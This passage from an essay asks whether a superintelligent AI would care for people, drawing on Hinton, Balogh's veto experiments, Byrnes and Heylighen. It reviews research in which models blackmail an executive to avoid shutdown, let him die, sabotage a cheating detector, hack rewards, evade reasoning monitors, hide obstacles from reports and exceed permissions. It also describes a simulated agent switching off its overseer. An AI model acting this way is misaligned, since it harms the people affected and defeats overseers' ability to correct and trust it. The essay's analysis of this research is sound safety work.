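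The baby's control is also limited. It can get food, comfort and attention, but it doesn't choose where the family lives or whether to be vaccinated. It needs this arrangement for only a few years, while humans would stay in the baby's position unless they found a way to become as smart as the AI.

### A child network in a world of thirsty people

Csaba Balogh, a researcher at Semmelweis University in Hungary, has tried to make Hinton's idea testable. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) starts from the idea that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. A "mother" network teaches a "child" network to put people's welfare first and is then removed. Balogh wanted to know whether the child would still put people's welfare first when it met new people, learned new things and had more to gain from ignoring their welfare.

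The child lives in a small simulated world with a few people in it, at first Anna and Béla. At each step there is a 50 percent chance that someone asks for water, and the child has two steps to bring it. The water may be clean or poisoned. The child can give someone water, replace the water, do a task of its own for a reward, or do a faster version that earns one more point but uses up the time left to help. Giving the right person clean water earns three points of thanks. Balogh compares the child to a boy or girl who is playing a video game when somebody asks for a drink.

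Balogh supplies a "vocabulary of harm" before learning starts, and the child can't change it. Poisoning someone gets a grade of 0, failing to bring water in time gets 0.2, and anything harmless gets 1. The grades depend on what happens to the person, not on what anyone reports.

The child then learns to grade actions by their later consequences too. Suppose that someone is thirsty, the water is poisoned and two steps remain:

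| Action | Grade for immediate effect | Grade after looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do the fast task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |

If the child carries on with its own task, nobody is harmed at first. But one step later it can only poison the person or let them go thirsty, so carrying on gets a low grade.

Finally, a veto limits the child to actions with a grade of at least 0.5, or to the highest-graded action if none reaches that. Among the permitted actions, the child picks the one it likes best. While the mother is present, she stops the child whenever it proposes something harmful and takes the right action instead. The child gets no reward for the attempt, and it learns to reproduce her judgements.

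### Why the child doesn't learn to care by itself

Balogh proves that a learner whose objective ignores the people affected never learns to care about them. If two worlds differ only in which outcomes count as harm, and these labels affect neither what the learner observes nor its reward, it will learn the same behaviour in both. Balogh checked this by reversing every label, and the child's learning didn't change. A child without the measure of harm left people thirsty at a rate of 0.354 per step. Because it almost never brought anyone water, it also almost never poisoned anyone.

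The proof takes one line, and the result is close to a definition. It is still useful against the idea that enough learning will produce concern, whatever an AI is learning to do. But it doesn't apply if the learner imitates people who care or is thanked for helping, because its training then depends on what happens to others. Balogh says the theorem leaves open whether care can arise from richer training and whether a language model's knowledge about care has any effect.

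### Why a weight on care isn't enough

To make an AI considerate, Balogh first tried two versions of the obvious approach, making harm less attractive to it, before settling on the veto.

The first is a fixed penalty. If the child loses *c* points for harming someone and earns three points of thanks for helping, it prefers harm as soon as its own task is worth more than 3 + *c* points. For example, a penalty of 1,000 points protects people only until the task is worth more than 1,003.

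The second multiplies the value of every harmful action by a weight below 1. With a weight of 0.01, a harmful action worth 100 points counts as 1, but one worth 100,000 still counts as 1,000. A large enough prize can therefore overcome any weight above zero. In the water world, where an ordinary task earns one point, a single prize of about 36 points overcomes a weight of 0.5. Overcoming a weight of 0.01 takes 3,391 points, and overcoming a weight of one in a million takes about 34 million. A general rise in rewards is less of a danger because it also makes the child's future after helping more valuable, so it overcomes only weights above about 0.94.

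Balogh shows that harm is ruled out, however much the child would gain, only if every permitted action ranks above every forbidden one. A veto ensures this, as does a fixed penalty that is large enough compared with a known limit on the child's gain. Nobody knows what that limit would be for a superintelligence.

This gives a stricter meaning to Hinton's demand that AI should care more about us than about itself. It is also stricter than any care found in nature. A prairie dog mother can abandon her litter when she is underweight because other needs can override her care, but nothing can override the care of Balogh's child.

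### Does the child's care survive further learning?

In the main test with growing rewards, the mother left after sixteen updates. The child moved to a world with four people, two of them new, and Balogh raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 points to 60 while the child kept learning. In all five runs, harm stayed as low as a perfect helper could have kept it.

Balogh had to design the child carefully so that it would help strangers. A child that had learned the names "Anna" and "Béla" failed a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh solved this by describing every situation with 27 roles, such as whether a person needs help and how much time is left, instead of names. Judgements learned with two people then transferred to worlds of up to 128 people without new training.

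Bad influences can still wear the child's judgement down. Suppose that a fraction *f* of what it learns comes from a voice that calls everything fine, and so gives every action a grade of 1. The grade for letting someone go thirsty then moves towards

(1 − *f*) × 0.2 + *f* × 1

which reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when *f* is 37.5 percent. For poisoning, the figure is 50 percent. When Balogh set the fraction at 40 percent, the veto began to let harmful choices through after 27 steps, and at higher fractions it failed sooner. But across the four fractions that broke the veto, the child took between 129 and 535 more steps to start making harmful choices at a noticeable rate. Somebody watching only its behaviour would have had no warning during that time.

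The source of the child's information about harm mattered even more. Balogh gave two children a new action, hiding, which earned the same reward as the fast task and concealed the thirsty person. The child that had learned its grades from reports chose hiding at almost every step and did 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm, while the reported harm was zero. The other had learned from what happened to people. It treated a request that disappeared without anyone getting water as a failure to help, and it never chose hiding when someone would suffer for it. Even this child would be unreliable if it could fake the relief. This is a concern for any plan to train an AI on people's reports of how they are doing.

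In a last set of tests, Balogh let the child's internal representations change as well. A network can lose a distinction while learning something unrelated. The protected networks accepted a learning step only if they could still make every required judgement with a margin to spare, and without settings so extreme that a small disturbance would upset them. Otherwise they tried a smaller step or skipped it.

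Balogh tested this in the water world and in a second one, where the child must answer people without saying a harmful word. The extra training deliberately pushed harmful and harmless speech together. Among the unprotected networks, one came to permit the harmful word, and two forbade every possible action in some situations, which would prevent the child from helping a thirsty person.

Each of the three protected networks then went through 162 starting situations, for a total of 486 episodes, and none caused avoidable harm. They completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word. The other 216 episodes were about water. In 54 of those, it was already too late to help safely, so the child let the person go thirsty instead of poisoning them. With no veto, a child caused avoidable harm in 144 of the 162 situations and earned about three times as much for itself.

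### How far the experiment goes

These perfect scores come from a world small enough to check completely, where no episode lasted longer than two actions. The guarantees require the child to have a correct model of the consequences of its actions, a list of harms written by people, and a full description of every role. They also assume that nothing tampers with the veto or the rule for accepting new learning. Balogh gave the child more to gain from misbehaving, but the child never became more intelligent than its mother.

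Small changes to the world broke the guarantee. When two people could be thirsty at the same time, the old 27 judgements allowed unsafe actions because they couldn't represent that one remaining step isn't enough to help both. A limited supply of water caused similar failures. A superintelligence would keep meeting situations that its teachers hadn't described.

Byrnes describes this difficulty as a dilemma. If an AI keeps updating its gut reactions from some signal of what is good, it will eventually invent something that makes the signal no longer match what people meant. If it stops updating them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they did. Values pose a similar choice. Without locking in a value such as "torture is bad", nobody can predict what the AI will want later, but locking it in prevents moral growth and may leave the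 AI brittle. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept and leans towards letting reactions and values go on changing, whereas Balogh's child has a fixed list of harms.

An AI that works with ordinary language would also have to recognise from a stranger's words who needs what, a step that is still missing. Balogh leaves open whether large models form anything like the 27 roles internally. Training could affect their care in ways that are hard to see. Balogh cites experiments in which one model picked up another's traits from its outputs, even when these were only number sequences. A mother network might pass on its care, or an unnoticed fault, in the same way.

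### When one side has all the power

Balogh's child obeys a veto, whereas human mothers, or AIs with human-like social drives, would behave well because of what they want and how they see themselves. Byrnes was long undecided about whether such motives would survive if one side became vastly more powerful, and he wrote up the argument as a dialogue between an imagined pessimist and optimist.

The desire for prestige is sometimes a very important motive in people, but the pessimist argues that a superintelligence that wanted people's admiration could brainwash them into adoring it. The pessimist's next example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would stop it from telling them. On this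 view, the desire for approval leads people of similar power to cooperate because they can catch and shame each other, but it would not make a superintelligence nice to humans.

The optimist replies that the desire for approval also produces pride, which doesn't need a real audience. People can care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character because it doesn't exist. The pessimist answers that pride lasts only with occasional reminders from reality, since people start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he held great power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". If humans do need such reminders, perhaps developers could find out why and build an AI that doesn't need them.

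One example is thin evidence, and Lee was never as far above his citizens as a superintelligence would be above everyone.

The honesty example also gives the optimist a better argument. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind. But when he is confident that he's right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, even though he knows it will annoy them. So he doesn't seem to be avoiding disapproval in general. He takes pride in being honest and correct, and he would feel he had failed that standard even in private.

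Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way. An AI that only feared getting caught would wait to misbehave until it had a very good plan for getting away with it.

The right motive is hard to instill because the wrong one is easier to learn. An AI that wants a particular person's approval succeeds whenever that person approves, whether or not it was honest, so Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. He has more hope for pride that grows out of something the AI already enjoys, as a man who loves wine may come to take pride in knowing about it. Similarly, an AI that hated feeling confused might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes calls the mechanism hazy in places, and the pessimist he voices calls the plan a "Rube Goldberg" machine. The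 plan would also produce an honest AI more directly than a caring one.

The dialogue also describes a slower danger. An AI that wanted a particular future and also wanted to respect society's norms could satisfy both desires by gradually shifting the norms until they permitted that future. The optimist thinks an AI proud of its conduct would notice what it was doing and object. Byrnes thinks this depends on the balance between the two motives, and doesn't know what the right balance is.

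### Would an AI keep its care if it could remove it?

Hinton thinks care would last mainly because a caring AI would want to keep it. At Ai4, he said most of his AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they wouldn't want people to die. He told Zhao that this would hold even for an AI that could rewrite its own code. Most human mothers wouldn't switch off their instincts if they could, even though life would be easier, because they know their child would suffer.

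This is the goal-preservation argument applied to love. It is a good argument for an AI that already cares deeply, but it applies less to one that cares a little and wants many other things. The comparison with mothers is also untested, since no mother has ever been able to switch off her maternal instinct. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), citing the news agency EFE, reports that Hinton himself expressed doubts at the Starmus science festival in October 2026. He questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would persist in a system able to change its own code.

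Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep its care, but did test a related choice. During its upbringing, some versions of the child could switch the mother off to stop her interrupting its work. Doing so was worthwhile for the child whenever the reward for helping was less than about 82 percent of the reward for its own task. When helping earned three points and the task earned six, the child frequently switched her off in all five runs. The veto didn't prevent this because it protects thirsty people, not the mother.

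The veto might not prevent its own deletion either. The child's measure scores an action by whether harm would still be avoidable afterwards, assuming that the child chooses well from then on. A child that deleted its veto could still choose well, so the deletion would probably get a good score. But after the deletion, the child would have no reason to choose well and could earn about three times as much.

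Hinton's mother and Balogh's child therefore have opposite weaknesses. The mother wants her baby to live, so she has a reason to keep her instincts, but her care is one desire among several and a large enough gain might outweigh it. No gain can outweigh the child's veto while it is in place, but the veto isn't something the child wants, so the child lacks the mother's reason to keep it. An AI that was safe in both respects would have to put people first and want to go on doing so.

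Byrnes thinks his own plans would survive self-modification if they worked at all, though he says he hasn't thought about it very carefully. An AI can also lose its care unintentionally, by making a mistake when it builds a more capable successor. A devoted AI mother would have the same problem as Hinton's developers, who don't yet know how to make something smarter than themselves care.

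## Do today's language models show concern for people, and does it grow with ability?

Developers don't yet know how to give a superintelligence a mother's love, but today's language models are already patient with people and seem kind to them. Nobody wrote rules for most of this behaviour. If it came with the models' intelligence, a superintelligence might have it too. So it matters where the kindness comes from, and whether it lasts when a model has another goal.

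### The argument that models absorb human values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026), a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a detailed case for optimism. The argument starts with why living things want anything. An organism dies unless it keeps feeding and repairing itself, so natural selection has given it internal signals that steer it away from death. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. Competition for food and other resources also gave animals a drive for dominance, which Heylighen thinks is why human history has so many wars and coups.

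Language models have no such history. Developers and customers select them for being useful, and users supply their goals. If the power failed, a model would do nothing to restore it. Heylighen concludes that we shouldn't worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate people, because nothing in the way companies make it would produce that desire.

A model does acquire values, though, from the text it learns to predict. Writers mostly describe conduct that their readers would accept, and they publish condemnations of murder far more often than plans for it. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" is therefore much more likely to continue with "morally wrong" than with "a type of motor sport". Heylighen thinks the same process guides a model through a long plan. In his view, a model asked to design the most efficient paperclip factory possible would never propose human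 flesh as a raw material, even if it knew how to use it, because no plausible plan contains that step.

He also argues that an intelligent system needs values like these. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of about 60 turns could follow 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. No computer could examine them all, so a mind has to ignore nearly everything and attend to what is relevant. Researchers call this the frame problem.

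Heylighen thinks humans solve the frame problem with values, which direct their attention to what matters, and language models solve it with values they absorbed from humans. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle to making them, from termites to sunspots, and would never finish. He therefore thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, and that any other AI that separated intelligence from values would run into the frame problem.

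### Can a mind know what is relevant without caring about people?

Chess is an awkward example for this argument. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far better at chess than any human without studying human games. It played against itself and learned from its wins and losses which positions were promising, so it had to examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. It needed a learned sense of what matters for winning, but that sense had nothing to do with people.

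The real world is much harder than chess, but the same point seems to apply. An intelligent agent needs some way to tell which facts deserve attention, and the answer depends on its goals. A burglar and a visiting nurse notice different things about the same house. Heylighen is right that no mind can evaluate everything from scratch, and this is a good objection to one picture of the paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't follow that the shortcuts a mind uses must lead it to be kind.

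The human text that models learn from is a better reason for hope, although it depicts cruel people as well as kind ones. To predict the text of a thriller, a model has to learn how a blackmailer thinks. A little extra training is enough to make a model answer empathy questionnaires as a psychopath might, so models can evidently write as people who don't care about others. Developers train them to write as a helpful assistant, but this is one of many characters a model could play, and its kindness is only as reliable as that training.

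Heylighen's factory example also assumes that a model chooses each step because a human might plausibly write it. That was roughly true of early chatbots. But companies now also use rewards to train models on long tasks such as fixing software, where the score may depend on whether the program passes its tests. This training makes a step more likely if it raises the score, even if no decent programmer would take it. Heylighen warns that pressure to maximise a single measure invites this kind of cheating. He treats such pressure as something "some misguided company" might apply, but milder versions of it are already part of ordinary training.

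### Compassionate replies

Language models are very good at sounding compassionate. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read people's descriptions of good and bad personal experiences and rated how compassionate the replies from an AI and from humans were. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and when participants knew which replies the AI had written.

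That could make AI useful to people who need a sympathetic answer at three in the morning. But the participants were judging text written for somebody else. Compassion also requires a motive to relieve suffering, and we can only see how strong that motive is when it competes with something else, as when a crisis responder gives up an evening to stay on the line after a shift ends. The AI had nothing to lose by writing warmly, which is what its training rewarded.

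Heylighen accepts this about feelings. He thinks models learned to mimic an empathic person because people rewarded them for it, and that the same rewards made them sycophantic. He notes that some people have developed psychosis or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their delusions or despair. The chatbot may have sounded very supportive in those conversations, but a compassionate friend would sometimes have disagreed.

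### Whose lives count?

Researchers can also look for a model's priorities by making it choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs of possible outcomes and asked which they preferred. The researchers then estimated an average value μ and a spread σ for each outcome, so that the chance of a model choosing *A* over *B* was

Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

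where Φ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model answered at random, or preferred *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, no set of values would fit its choices well. The fit improved as models became more capable, and circular preferences became rare.

More consistent preferences were not necessarily kinder or fairer. By varying the number of people in each outcome, the researchers could work out how many lives of one kind a model treated as equal to one life of another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives. It also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were also more opposed to later changes in their values, as the goal-preservation argument predicts.

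The exact ratios may be unreliable. The models had to pick one of two options, and the researchers fitted curves in which each additional life adds less value than the one before, so a slight preference can become a large ratio. The models also couldn't act on their answers. But these weights are still a problem for the idea that models simply absorb human values, since few people would endorse them and no developer chose them.

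Tests about animals are also relevant because humans might be to a superintelligence roughly what animals are to us. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found that language models could recognise statements that discriminate against animals but rarely condemned them. The models often made excuses for harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. This fits Heylighen's theory well, because human writing has the same double standard.

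When they had to choose whom to save, the models picked one human over several animals more often than people did. But their choices seemed to depend more on mental capacity than on species. They showed no preference for the human when a human and an animal had equal capacities, and they tended to favour an animal described as more capable than the human. A superintelligence that kept this principle would have reason to rank other superintelligences above us.

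### How narrow training can make a model hostile

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about harming or ruling people. When the researchers asked the trained model open questions about other subjects, it sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to a bored user. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

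When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not make the model hostile. The hostility depended on the apparent intention behind the code, as if the model had learned what sort of character writes such things.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters, and could make a model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening that pattern. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour. So a model's apparent kindness is easy to remove and fairly easy to restore.

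Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about AI, said at the time that this finding was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. If training a model to do one bad thing makes it bad in general, then its good qualities must be connected, and training it to do one good thing might improve the rest. Kindness might spread without anyone planning it, as hostility did. But a mistake in one small part of a superintelligence's training could then also shape its general character.

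MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic version in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending a program early so that its tests appeared to pass. At the same point in training, it also began misbehaving in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

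Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but some of the misalignment remained when it used software tools to carry out tasks. Someone judging it only by its conversations would have thought the problem was solved. The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but its behavior mostly didn't get worse in other ways.

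### When people are in the way

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested what sixteen models from several companies would do when people threatened their goals or their continued operation. In one scenario, the model manages email at a fictional company and learns that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of trials and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. In a more extreme scenario, where Kyle is trapped in a room with dangerously little oxygen, most of the models were willing to cancel the call for help and let him die.

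Heylighen also mentions blackmail, as something a model might attempt on behalf of a user who is about to lose a job, but he thinks guardrails can prevent anything so obviously wrong. His theory could also explain the experiment, because a writer would set up a blackmail plot with a secret affair and a deadline, which makes blackmail a plausible continuation. But if so, a model doesn't need an animal's drive to survive to act as if it had one, because human writing is full of characters who want to live.

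Training also reduced the problem. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards had stopped blackmailing anyone in this test, and that training on the reasons for good behaviour worked better than training on examples alone. Because developers achieved this deliberately, after an earlier, highly capable model had failed, it is encouraging evidence that concern can be designed into a model, but not that it emerges on its own.

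### Emotion-like states inside a model

If a model's behaviour is ambiguous, examining its internal activity may help. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity and found a characteristic pattern for each emotion. The patterns also appeared in ordinary conversations where the emotion was relevant.

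The researchers then strengthened or weakened individual patterns. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a programming task, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it less likely to do either. Since these patterns affect what the model does, a model might have something that works like concern even if it feels nothing.

But strengthening the "loving" or "happy" pattern made the model more sycophantic, and weakening such patterns made it harsher. A pattern learned from human descriptions of love can evidently make a model agree with someone instead of helping them. The researchers also couldn't always tell the model's state from its words, since a model pushed towards desperation could cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm.

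Heylighen argues that upsetting a model has no lasting effect on it, because its trained network stays the same and the only trace is in the text of the conversation. The experiment doesn't contradict this, but even a temporary effect could matter, because many harmful decisions take less time than a conversation.

### Are newer models better?

Heylighen cites research showing that models that reason better also do better at moral reasoning, and he thinks recent ones have reached the highest levels on a standard scale of moral development. These results don't show that the models care about people, just as gifted children's scores on such tests don't show that the children do. How models behave is better evidence, and in 2026 OpenAI released enough of them in quick succession to allow a comparison.

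OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model of that name, launched in September, as the most intelligent and aligned in the world. One new test gave models a difficult or impossible task and measured whether they would exceed their permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This comparison could suggest that greater ability brings better behaviour, but it covers only two models.

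The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reversed part of this progress. OpenAI had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) explains that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

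Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

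OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. According to its safety report, reviewed in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complained that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, but we would expect this sort of fault from reward training.

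These comparisons can't isolate the effect of intelligence, because OpenAI changed its training as well as the models' abilities. But they count against any simple rule that smarter models behave better. They also measure honesty and obedience more than compassion. A model could follow its instructions perfectly without caring about anyone, or break them out of compassion for somebody.

Even when a more capable model behaves better, people may not be safer. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, but also thought it probably posed more alignment-related risk than any earlier model. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model, explains that a more capable model can do more harm on the rarer occasions when it misbehaves. For example, if a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does a hundred times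 as much damage each time, the expected damage is ten times as high.

### Testing how the strong treat the weak

None of these tests directly measures how an AI treats someone it has power over. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, IBM researchers Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (June 2025) proposed one that would. Their Shepherd Test puts a capable AI in charge of weaker agents to see what it does. The name refers to the way a shepherd looks after sheep and protects them from predators, but also controls them and sometimes kills them.

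The researchers describe a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps malfunctioning and a simulated pet that sometimes needs charging. The main robot gets rewards only for keeping the house clean, orderly, efficient and safe, and has no rules about how to treat the others. It might free the cleaning robot when that robot gets stuck, or keep the pet away from the charger to save electricity. The researchers would also ask the main robot to justify its choices.

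The pet is a better test of concern than the cleaner. Freeing the cleaner helps to keep the floor clean, so even a completely selfish robot would do it. Charging the pet uses electricity and brings the robot no benefit, so doing it anyway would show something closer to care. The proposal accounts for this difference by counting only care that brings the stronger agent no direct benefit.

An AI could pass the Shepherd Test without being safe. The formal version gives the AI four scores between 0 and 1, for using weaker agents, controlling them, caring for them and putting its own survival first. To pass, it needs scores well above 0.5 on use, control and self-preservation, while the threshold for care is in a range that the proposal doesn't specify. Bouneffouf and colleagues want to detect when an AI has begun to behave like a dominant species, and they based the test on how humans treat animals.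 They also hope that an AI that passes would avoid "domesticating" humans, but a farmer who is fond of his pigs and eats them could score high on all four.

So far, the Shepherd Test is only a concept. If someone runs it, the care score and the AI's behavior when caring means giving something up will be more informative than the AI's justifications, because language models can write a good justification for almost anything.

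### Good behaviour under supervision

Harmful behavior in a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. A model that harms people in a realistic test has a fault that developers need to fix, but one that behaves well may care about people or may have learned what testers want. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed an executive in 55 percent of the trials where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those where it wrote that the situation was a test.

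The problem is getting harder as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some experiments it was better at hiding things from the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra could evade such monitoring, mostly when researchers instructed it to. However, GPT-6 Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI admitted, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that if the model were deliberately underperforming, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

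Even if today's models never faked concern for people, their behavior wouldn't settle whether a superintelligence would protect humanity. Today's models run on computers that people own, power and repair, and developers can retrain a model that misbehaves. A superintelligence might not need people and might be able to stop them from retraining it. Researchers can describe that situation to a model, but they can't safely put a model in it.

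Despite his reassurance, Heylighen warns against letting AI agents copy themselves, because agents that needed electricity to multiply could start competing with humans for it. Selection would then favour the agents that made the most copies, and an agent that left some electricity for people out of concern for them would make fewer.

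## Would a highly capable AI need a sense of beauty or curiosity?

Even a superintelligence without compassion might protect people if it found them beautiful or interesting. Unlike compassion, a sense of beauty and curiosity seem useful to any mind that wants to understand the world, including one that cares about nobody. If an AI couldn't become highly capable without them, developers wouldn't need to build them in deliberately.

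### The case for taste and curiosity

Mathematicians often report that beauty guides them to discoveries. In 1908, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that the unconscious mind forms a huge number of combinations of ideas and uses a feeling for beauty to select the few that deserve conscious attention. Nobody can follow every possible chain of deductions, so a sense of which ones look promising saves much work.

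Taste also helps mathematicians decide which questions to ask. In *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes the computing pioneer John von Neumann, who warned that a field that drifts too far from its source can become "a disorganized mass of details and complexities" unless people with exceptionally good taste guide it. Woit thinks this has happened to string theory.

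An AI that invents its own conjectures has the same problem, because something has to choose which ones are worth keeping. Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that a machine could list true statements forever, and that AI systems already produce conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them.

Curiosity, by contrast, seems useful because it leads to facts nobody had planned to use. People studied prime numbers for over two thousand years before anyone used them to protect credit card details. An agent that investigated only what it already had a use for would have missed what they found.

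A highly capable AI would need something to serve the purposes that curiosity and a sense of beauty serve in humans. It is less clear that the AI would have to value beauty or discovery for its own sake.

### Beauty as a short description

Schmidhuber's theory is the most precise attempt to connect beauty with intelligence. It starts from compression, which means storing data in fewer bits by finding a pattern in it. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, takes only a few symbols to write down, but it captures much of what there is to record about falling apples. According to Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, an observer finds something more beautiful than comparable things if it can describe it in fewer bits. Interest is the rate at which the description is getting shorter:

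interest ∝ −*dL*/*dt*

where *L* is the number of bits the observer needs at time *t*.

Suppose that you look several times at a drawing made of overlapping circles, and gradually work out how the artist constructed it:

| Look | Bits you need to describe it | Bits saved since the last look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | – |
| 2 | 900 | 100 |
| 3 | 750 | 150 |
| 4 | 700 | 50 |
| 5 | 700 | 0 |

The drawing is most interesting at the third look, when you are learning fastest. By the fifth, it is as beautiful to you as it will ever be, but it has become dull. Schmidhuber wrote that "known beauty is boring" in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007).

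The theory explains why a dark room and a screen of random noise are both boring. The room takes almost no bits to describe and the noise takes a huge number, but neither description ever gets shorter. The theory also explains why people get tired of a song they have just heard ten times, and why they don't enjoy one that sounds completely chaotic to them.

In this theory, beauty depends on the observer. Schmidhuber suggests that people prefer faces like their own because they see their own in the mirror every day and need little extra information to describe similar ones. People who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than others do. Even if Schmidhuber is right, an AI with different senses and memory would presumably find different things beautiful than humans do.

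He also doesn't claim that every intelligent system has a curiosity drive. He says that a sufficiently general learner with some other goal would discover curiosity by itself and use it as far as it helped. He would build the drive in because discovering it would waste a lot of computation. This is an argument about efficient design, and an AI without the built-in drive could still treat curiosity purely as a means.

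### Does compression explain mathematical taste?

Mathematics is a good place to test the theory because researchers can measure the length of statements and proofs. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mathematics humans value is the small part of all possible mathematics that compresses well. In its simplest example, writing one thousand takes a thousand tally strokes but only four digits in ordinary notation.

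Definitions do the same for more complicated ideas, and mathematicians build definitions out of other definitions. Aksenov and colleagues studied Mathlib, a huge library of mathematics written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. With each further layer of definitions, entries roughly doubled in length when written out in full but stayed about the same length in the library. The longest entry would take about 10<sup>104</sup> symbols to write out in full.

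They suggest that AI systems could use compression as a guide to what is interesting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) similarly proposes that AI agents exploring mathematics should look for areas that compress well, because these are the most likely to be fruitful and explainable.

Gangloff tested how well such measures match mathematicians' choices. The people who write Mathlib mark some theorems as the main results of a file. Given one marked and one unmarked theorem from the same area of mathematics, a good measure should rank the marked one higher. Guessing is right 50 percent of the time. The ratio of a proof's length to its statement's length, a rough measure of how much the statement compresses, was right about 69 percent of the time. A model that combined many features, such as the length of the statement and the range of subjects the proof drew on,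 was right about 78 percent of the time.

So compression is only part of mathematical taste. The favoured theorems also tend to have proofs that are long for the size of their statements, although mathematicians like short proofs. A theorem can be interesting because its statement is simple but very hard to prove, and people may then spend decades looking for an elegant proof.

### Beauty as an accident of evolution

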